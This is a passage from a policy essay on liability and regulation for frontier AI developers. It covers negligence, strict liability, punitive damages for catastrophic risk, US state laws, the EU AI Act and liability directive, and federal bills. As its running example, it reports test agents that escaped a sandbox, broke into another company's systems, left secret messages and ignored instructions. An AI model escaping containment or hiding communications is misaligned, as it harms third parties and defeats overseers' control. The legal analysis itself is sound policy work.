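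The case for negligence also depends on a court being able to identify the missing precaution. This was easy in July 2026 because OpenAI published its own mistakes. A less open company might publish nothing, and if California cannot get detailed answers with subpoenas, a small business will probably learn even less. Frontier developers change their methods every few months, so judges have few established practices to compare those methods with.

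Weil's case for strict liability would be stronger if OpenAI had run its monitoring software, stopped the test in June and added better barriers, and the agents had still got out through an unknown flaw. Under a negligence rule, Hugging Face would then bear the loss, though it got no benefit from the test and had no say in it. Strict liability would put the cost on OpenAI, which chose to run the test.

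Strict liability would also affect decisions that a negligence court seldom examines. OpenAI found that the incident was driven mainly by agents using an enormous amount of computing effort on tasks that no model had ever solved. A negligence court would ask whether the company had watched those agents, but would be much less likely to ask whether the company needed to run so many of them for so long. A developer that has to pay for the harm from every escape has a reason to ask that second question itself.

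Strict liability would discourage testing only if it covered accidents in tests but not harm from released models. The usual objection is that it would punish safety work, because OpenAI ran the test to find out how dangerous its models were. A developer that has to pay for testing accidents might test less and release models it understands badly. But if it also had to pay for harm after release, when millions of people use the model, testing less would cost it more than it saved.

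LASST's phrase about OpenAI's agents suggests a third way to reach the same result. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful, and a court could treat agents the same way. An employer may not be liable if the employee was pursuing his own purposes, and OpenAI could argue that nobody assigned its agents to Hugging Face. But they went there to do better on the test OpenAI had set them, which makes them more like a delivery driver who speeds to finish his round than one who takes the van on holiday. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the law sets standards that make a driver's speeding a wrong but sets none for agents.

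Contracts work well between companies that deal with each other. A bank that buys an AI agent can negotiate over who pays if it sends money to the wrong account, and can ask for a lower price if the developer refuses to pay. The two sides know more about the risk than a judge does. The bank also still has a reason to set sensible limits on the agent. The study of aircraft owners suggests it might lose that reason if the developer refunded everything.

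Hugging Face never bought an agent from OpenAI. OpenAI was its customer, so the two could in theory have agreed on who would pay for a break-in, though few companies would have thought to negotiate over an attack by a customer's test software. The owner of the application on Modal had no such opportunity, and neither do most of the people whom a frontier system could harm. Consumers have contracts with developers, but they accept the terms without reading them. Contracts can therefore settle losses among businesses, while strangers have to rely on tort law. If courts allowed a developer's terms to limit claims by outsiders, people with no bargaining power would bear the losses.

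### Damages for a disaster that has not happened

None of these rules gives a developer enough reason to avoid a disaster that would bankrupt it. Compulsory insurance does not solve the problem either, since no insurer could cover a loss of $10 trillion. Weil's proposal is to charge for the risk earlier, when the same kind of conduct causes a smaller accident that the developer can pay for. A court would add punitive damages to the ordinary ones:

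*added damages = expected harm too large to compensate ÷ chance of the smaller accident*

Suppose that a way of testing agents carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $100 million. The same testing has a 50% chance of causing a smaller accident that the developer can pay for, such as a break-in at another company. If that accident happens, the court adds $200 million ($100 million ÷ 0.5) to the damages. The developer's expected payment for the risk of disaster is then $100 million, equal to the expected harm. The formula leaves out the company's own losses in the disaster, which are small by comparison.

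Suppose stronger containment would cost $30 million and halve the chance of each accident. The smaller accident would cost its victims $5 million. With ordinary damages alone, the containment would save the developer an expected $1.25 million, so it wouldn't be worth buying. The added damages would increase the expected savings by $50 million, so the developer would buy it.

Existing law is an obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless disregard, and the proposal would extend them to developers that meant no harm. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional, and in the example they are 40 times as large. In 2007 it also barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case, which may rule out punishing a developer for a disaster that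 never happened. A legislature might have more success with a civil penalty payable to the state. This would also avoid giving $200 million to a company that lost $5 million, a windfall that might make it less careful about its own security.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000, which would make the award $200 million, or 1 in a million, which would make it $20 million. Each side would hire experts to argue for its own estimate. Weil can fairly answer that ignoring the risk amounts to setting it at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. A regulator deciding how much containment to require has to make a similar guess, but it can make one guess for all companies and revise it later.

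Developers might also prevent small accidents without making a disaster less likely. Suppose a $10 million filter blocks the most obvious ways for agents to reach other companies' networks. It cuts the chance of a small accident from 50% to 5% but doesn't change the chance of a disaster. If the court still adds $200 million after a small accident, the developer's expected payment falls from $100 million to $10 million. After paying for the filter, the developer is $80 million better off on average.

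In principle the formula corrects for this, because dividing $100 million by 5% gives an award of $2 billion, which brings the expected payment back to $100 million. But the award grows as small accidents become rarer. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the award is $1 trillion, more than OpenAI is worth. The method is therefore less reliable for developers that have learned to prevent only small accidents than for those that have them often.

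A court could reduce the problem by adding damages only for accidents that resemble the disaster. A shopping assistant ordering the wrong shoes is almost no evidence about the risk of catastrophe, but hundreds of agents getting out of a sandbox, working together and ignoring their instructions is much stronger evidence. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". If these accidents carry the large award, a developer's best way to avoid it is to build containment that would also help in a disaster.

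It is harder to stop developers from hiding accidents. If a company hides four out of five, the chance that an accident both happens and comes to light is 10%, and the right award would be $1 billion. A court that doesn't know about the hidden accidents will award only $200 million, which cuts the company's expected payment from $100 million to $20 million. Companies also gain more from hiding accidents when awards are larger.

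OpenAI could hardly have hidden the Hugging Face incident for long, because Hugging Face's own investigation had found the name of one of OpenAI's machines. But Hugging Face is an AI company with software that analysed thousands of actions, and a chain of dental clinics would have found much less. Many of the 80 or more other losses of control may have left no victim who could report them, and California says OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about the full set.

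Laws that require developers to report serious incidents would make hiding them riskier. A court or legislature could also reduce the amount a company owes if it reports promptly, for instance by halving the $200 million if it tells the victim within days and opens its records to outside investigators. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of tracing the agents, and it let METR and Redwood read the agents' reasoning. If $200 million had depended on what that reasoning showed, OpenAI's lawyers would probably have advised against sharing it.

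## Frontier AI laws and who may enforce them

Three American states have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and all three leave it to the state attorney general to sue developers that break them. The European Union also relies on a regulator for these models, but a new directive makes it easier for injured people to sue the makers of software that reaches the market after December 9, 2026. In the US Congress, two senators have proposed a national right to sue AI developers, while others are drafting a law that would override the state laws.

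### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois delays its most demanding requirements for another year. All three cover "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models have passed this threshold, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm adds that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in these states can use, wherever the developer is based.

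The main duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident counts only if the model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without real human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

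The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, and so does the Illinois law, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The three laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
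| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue a developer for breaking the safety rules | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
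| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes |

Each developer writes its own framework, and the state can fine the developer for breaking it. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise little. If the company promises that staff will monitor every test of a hacking agent, one unmonitored test is a violation, but if it promises monitoring "where appropriate", the state has to argue about what was appropriate. The laws list subjects that a framework must cover, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers inside the company, but they set no minimum level of safety. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's comparison of the three laws, defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

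The Illinois audit has the same limitation. The auditor reports on whether the developer complied with the law, so a developer with a vague framework could pass. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, much as companies do with their financial auditors. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* tried to limit this conflict of interest by barring payments that depended on the audit's result. Despite these weaknesses, an audit could reveal that a company had monitoring software but did not run it on its most dangerous tests. OpenAI made that mistake in July 2026, and the public learned of it only because OpenAI published it.

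The duty to report critical safety incidents is narrow. Three of the four kinds of incident require a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's agents might have met that test when they left secret messages and took control of a shared service, but the company could dispute it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

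The reports also do little for victims, because they are exempt from public records laws. California will publish a yearly summary without the companies' names. If a hacker used an AI model to steal a dental chain's files, the chain would not learn from the summary which model he had used. Lawsuits over medical devices depended heavily on what the Food and Drug Administration published about failures, and these laws give plaintiffs much less information.

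### A $1 million fine and a $20 billion company

The same California analysis shows that lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York also cut its maximums by 90%. A first violation could originally have cost a developer $10 million, and each later one $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes. Suppose this developer discovers a critical safety incident and expects to lose $40 million in contracts by reporting it. If it didn't report the incident, and all three states later caught it and imposed the maximum fine for a first violation, it would pay $3 million. The fines alone would not persuade it to report, even if it were certain to be caught.

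However, a company that hides an incident risks more than the fine. Customers may leave when they find out, and a false statement about safety can support a much larger legal claim, like those OpenAI faces from several states. Employees may also reveal the incident. Illinois and California forbid developers to punish safety staff for reporting a danger, and California lets those employees sue, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*. This is the only private right of action in SB 53. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. New York left out both these protections and the audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

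Frontier AI laws have almost no enforcement record yet. Only California's law, SB 53, was in force by early December 2026, and the state does not appear to have collected a penalty under it. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, its main claims were public nuisance and unfair competition, which are much older than SB 53.

New York is still hiring the people who will enforce its RAISE Act. In September, Spangler (2026) reported the AI oversight office's first full-time hire in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17, a week after the oversight office opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers will pay for the oversight office through a yearly charge.

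New York's law forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without registering, which will at least give the state a name and address for each of them. The phone industry's register is stronger because other carriers must refuse calls from any company missing from it. New York's law does not require anyone to stop using an unregistered developer's model, so the state would have to act against the developer itself. That could be difficult if the developer has no office or assets in the United States.

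Industry support for the Illinois law may be another sign that its requirements are manageable. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it and that the Illinois House passed it unanimously.

### Should private lawyers enforce AI laws?

Goldberg and Hansen argue against private enforcement in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute. They say that lawyers who can collect a fixed sum for each violation will look for technical mistakes that hurt nobody, then sue on behalf of thousands of people and press for a settlement. In California, lawyers once sued car dealers for writing "APR" instead of "annual percentage rate". Voters ended many such suits in 2004 by requiring plaintiffs to have lost money or property.

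Their main modern example is the Illinois biometric law. They cite a study in which the average plaintiff received $506 and the lawyers received $11.5 million. That comparison is misleading because it sets one person's payment beside the lawyers' fee for an entire case. If 50,000 people each received $506, they would get $25.3 million in total, more than twice the lawyers' fee.

Their argument about regulators is better. An AI error may start with the developer, the business that used the model or the person who typed the request, and finding out which can take a long investigation. An attorney general can investigate before suing, and can let a company that acted in good faith correct the problem. In 2021 California's attorney general said that 75% of the companies his office had warned under the state's privacy law had since complied. A private lawyer paid from the settlement has less reason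 to accept a correction and drop the case.

But an attorney general may do nothing, as happened for more than a decade under the Texas face-data law, or act only after families have sued, as happened with chatbots. A small office can also be outmatched. New York's office began with one full-time employee for an industry that includes some of the world's most valuable companies.

Goldberg and Hansen accept that people who have suffered an injury should be able to sue, but they think existing law already lets them. Existing law does allow suits over discriminatory hiring decisions and false advertisements. It is less clear whether it covers a family whose child died after talking to a chatbot, because courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. A right to sue is less useful if plaintiffs must spend years establishing that it covers them.

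The safety laws are poorly suited to private suits because a late report or a missing paragraph in a framework usually injures no particular person. Allowing anyone to sue for $1,000 over these breaches would repeat the problem that Goldberg and Hansen describe. BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* notes that the Illinois law creates no private right of action, and New York's text expressly rules one out. But the California and New York laws preserve existing remedies, which matter when a breach leads to an injury. If an AI agent damaged a company's computers, the company could still sue for negligence and use the developer's failure to follow its framework as evidence of carelessness.

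Rhode Island's S0358, introduced in 2025 but not passed in that year's session, would go further. It would make a developer liable when its model injures someone who was not using it, provided that a person who behaved the same way would be liable and the user neither intended nor could have expected the behaviour. The victims in Weil's example, whose identities an AI agent stole while setting up a business, would not have to prove that the developer had been careless. New Jersey's chatbot bill instead protects users.

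The bill avoids most of the abuses that Goldberg and Hansen describe, because nobody could collect without an injury. It would still leave small losses uncompensated, since a person who lost $200 is unlikely to hire a lawyer. A fixed award for each injured person would help people recover small losses, and capping it at one award per person would prevent the multiplied damages that threatened White Castle.

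### The European Commission's powers

The EU's 2024 AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, sole authority over developers of general-purpose AI models. Developers must document how they built a model, give technical information to businesses that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing the models for safety, protecting them against theft and promptly reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

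The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Act gives injured people no right to damages, though a business that builds on a model can complain to the Commission about the model's developer.

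A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before putting a general-purpose model on the European market, unless the model is free, open and without systemic risk. The representative keeps the model's technical documents for ten years and answers the Commission's questions. If it believes the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Commission why.

Having a representative deals with one of the problems Greece had with Clearview, whose New York office never collected the regulator's papers. It does not by itself ensure that a fine is paid, because the representative does not owe the money. The power to remove a model from the market is a better threat, at least against a developer that wants European customers, but Clearview says it has no customers there.

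### Software under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets victims sue. It takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by December 9, 2026, so residents of a country that misses the deadline may have to wait to use it. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. An update that substantially changes an AI system counts as a new product.

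The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. This would settle the argument in the San Francisco cases. A victim has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. The developer cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability. It can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. This defence may become the most disputed part of the law for AI models, because their developers often can't predict how they will behave.

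If a plaintiff's claim is plausible, the court can also order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the plaintiff has shown that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can try to disprove these presumptions.

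The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses, and companies cannot claim. A French pensioner who sent money to a caller using a clone of her grandson's voice would get nothing under it, nor would a chain of clinics that was hacked. It also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a business, which probably protects a hobbyist who publishes a modified model. A company that uses the same model in a paid product is responsible for it.

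### An insulin app from Singapore

The directive sets out who else can be held liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU. Suppose a company in Singapore sells an AI app that advises people with diabetes on insulin doses. In 2027 a woman in Lyon buys it through an app store. The app misreads a photograph of her dinner and recommends three times the right dose. She spends a week in hospital, and her medical costs and lost pay come to €30,000.

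She can sue the Singapore company, since the manufacturer is always liable. But if the company ignores a French judgment, she will have to ask a Singapore court to enforce it, which could use up much of the award.

She can also sue the importer, if a European business brought the app to the EU market, or the company's authorized representative in the EU. European rules on medical devices normally require foreign makers to have a representative. If this one is a firm in Dublin, it owes her the full €30,000 and can try to recover it from the Singapore company. Unlike the AI Act, the directive makes the representative pay, but it does not ensure that the representative has much money. If the Dublin firm has only €10,000, she still has to seek the other €20,000 from the Singapore company.

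If there is no importer or representative, the claim can be brought against a fulfilment service, a business that stores, packs or ships products for others. Apps aren't physically shipped, so this step would rarely help with software, but it would if the AI came inside an insulin pump sent from a warehouse in Rotterdam.

When the victim can't identify any of these parties in the EU, a distributor, such as an online pharmacy that resold the app, becomes liable if it doesn't name its supplier or a responsible party in the EU within a month. The same rule applies to an online marketplace, but only if its page would lead an average customer to think that the marketplace, or a seller it controls, supplied the product. An app store that clearly names the Singapore company as the seller would probably not be liable to her.

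If the app ran on an American developer's general-purpose model and a defect in that model caused the wrong advice, she could also sue the developer, which is liable as the maker of a component. The representative that the AI Act required it to appoint could probably be liable too. Large developers may react as DuPont did and avoid small medical customers.

The EU had planned a second law for claims that the directive leaves out. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people who sue for negligence under national law. It would have given them access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for financial losses and claims by businesses therefore remain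 under 27 different national laws.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, a federal liability bill, in 2025. It would let the US Attorney General, any state attorney general, an injured person or a group of injured people sue a developer in federal court. All of them could seek damages and court orders, but only the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties.

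Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design or inadequate warnings, and for breaking an explicit promise about its product. It would also be liable for selling a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition, no matter how careful it had been, including when the harm came from misuse it could reasonably have foreseen. The bill counts financial loss and emotional distress as harm, so the pensioner in Ohio could use it to sue the company behind the voice-cloning tool. She would have four years to sue, starting when she should have discovered both the harm and its cause, which matters because she might not learn for a long time that a machine had made the call.

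Goldberg and Hansen want a developer that follows the regulations to be immune from suits. The bill would let a court consider compliance but still find the product defective. A product that breaks an applicable safety law would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks the law addresses. Depending on how courts read that rule, victims might be able to rely on a breach of SB 53 even though SB 53 does not let them sue.

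The bill's most useful idea is its treatment of deployers, the businesses that use or supply somebody else's AI system. A court would have to dismiss a deployer from the case if the developer was a party, was within the court's reach and could pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place and could then try to recover the money from the developer.

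An insurance broker with a chatbot on its website could leave a lawsuit early if the chatbot came from a large American developer. Suppose a new company offers a similar chatbot for $600 a year less, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $2 million judgment that the new company could not pay. The broker's expected loss is $2,000 a year, which is more than it saves. Victims would be more likely to find a defendant who could pay, but new developers would lose customers unless they could show that they had insurance.

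The bill would require a foreign developer to appoint an agent who lives in the United States before offering its system there. The Attorney General would publish a list of the agents and could ask a court to stop a developer that had not named one. The agent would only receive legal papers and, unlike an EU representative, would not have to pay damages. The American deployer would have to pay them instead. This plan works when an American broker uses a Singapore company's chatbot, but not when an individual downloads a foreign model that nobody in the United States supplied.

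### Federal bills that would override state laws

The AI LEAD Act would displace state laws only where they conflict with it, and states could adopt stronger protections. Other proposals would leave the states much less authority. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do it.

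In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to regulate the most advanced AI developers. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would require these developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

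A power to block a release would be stronger than anything in the three state laws. A company undeterred by a $3 million fine could lose billions if it had to delay a model for six months. Enforcement would also depend heavily on one federal office, which might be slow, short of staff or unwilling to act against a company the administration favours. If state attorneys general lost their powers at the same time, nobody else could step in the way families and states did over chatbots.

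How much victims would lose depends on the federal law's wording. A law that overrode only state rules on frontier AI would end SB 53 and similar state laws but leave negligence and product liability claims intact. A broader law could also remove those claims. Federal approval already has that effect for high-risk medical devices. If a federal office cleared an AI model for release, its developer would argue for the same protection.

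By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the AI LEAD Act or a law overriding state laws, and neither the CLAIM Act nor the Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking by AI agents had become law. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
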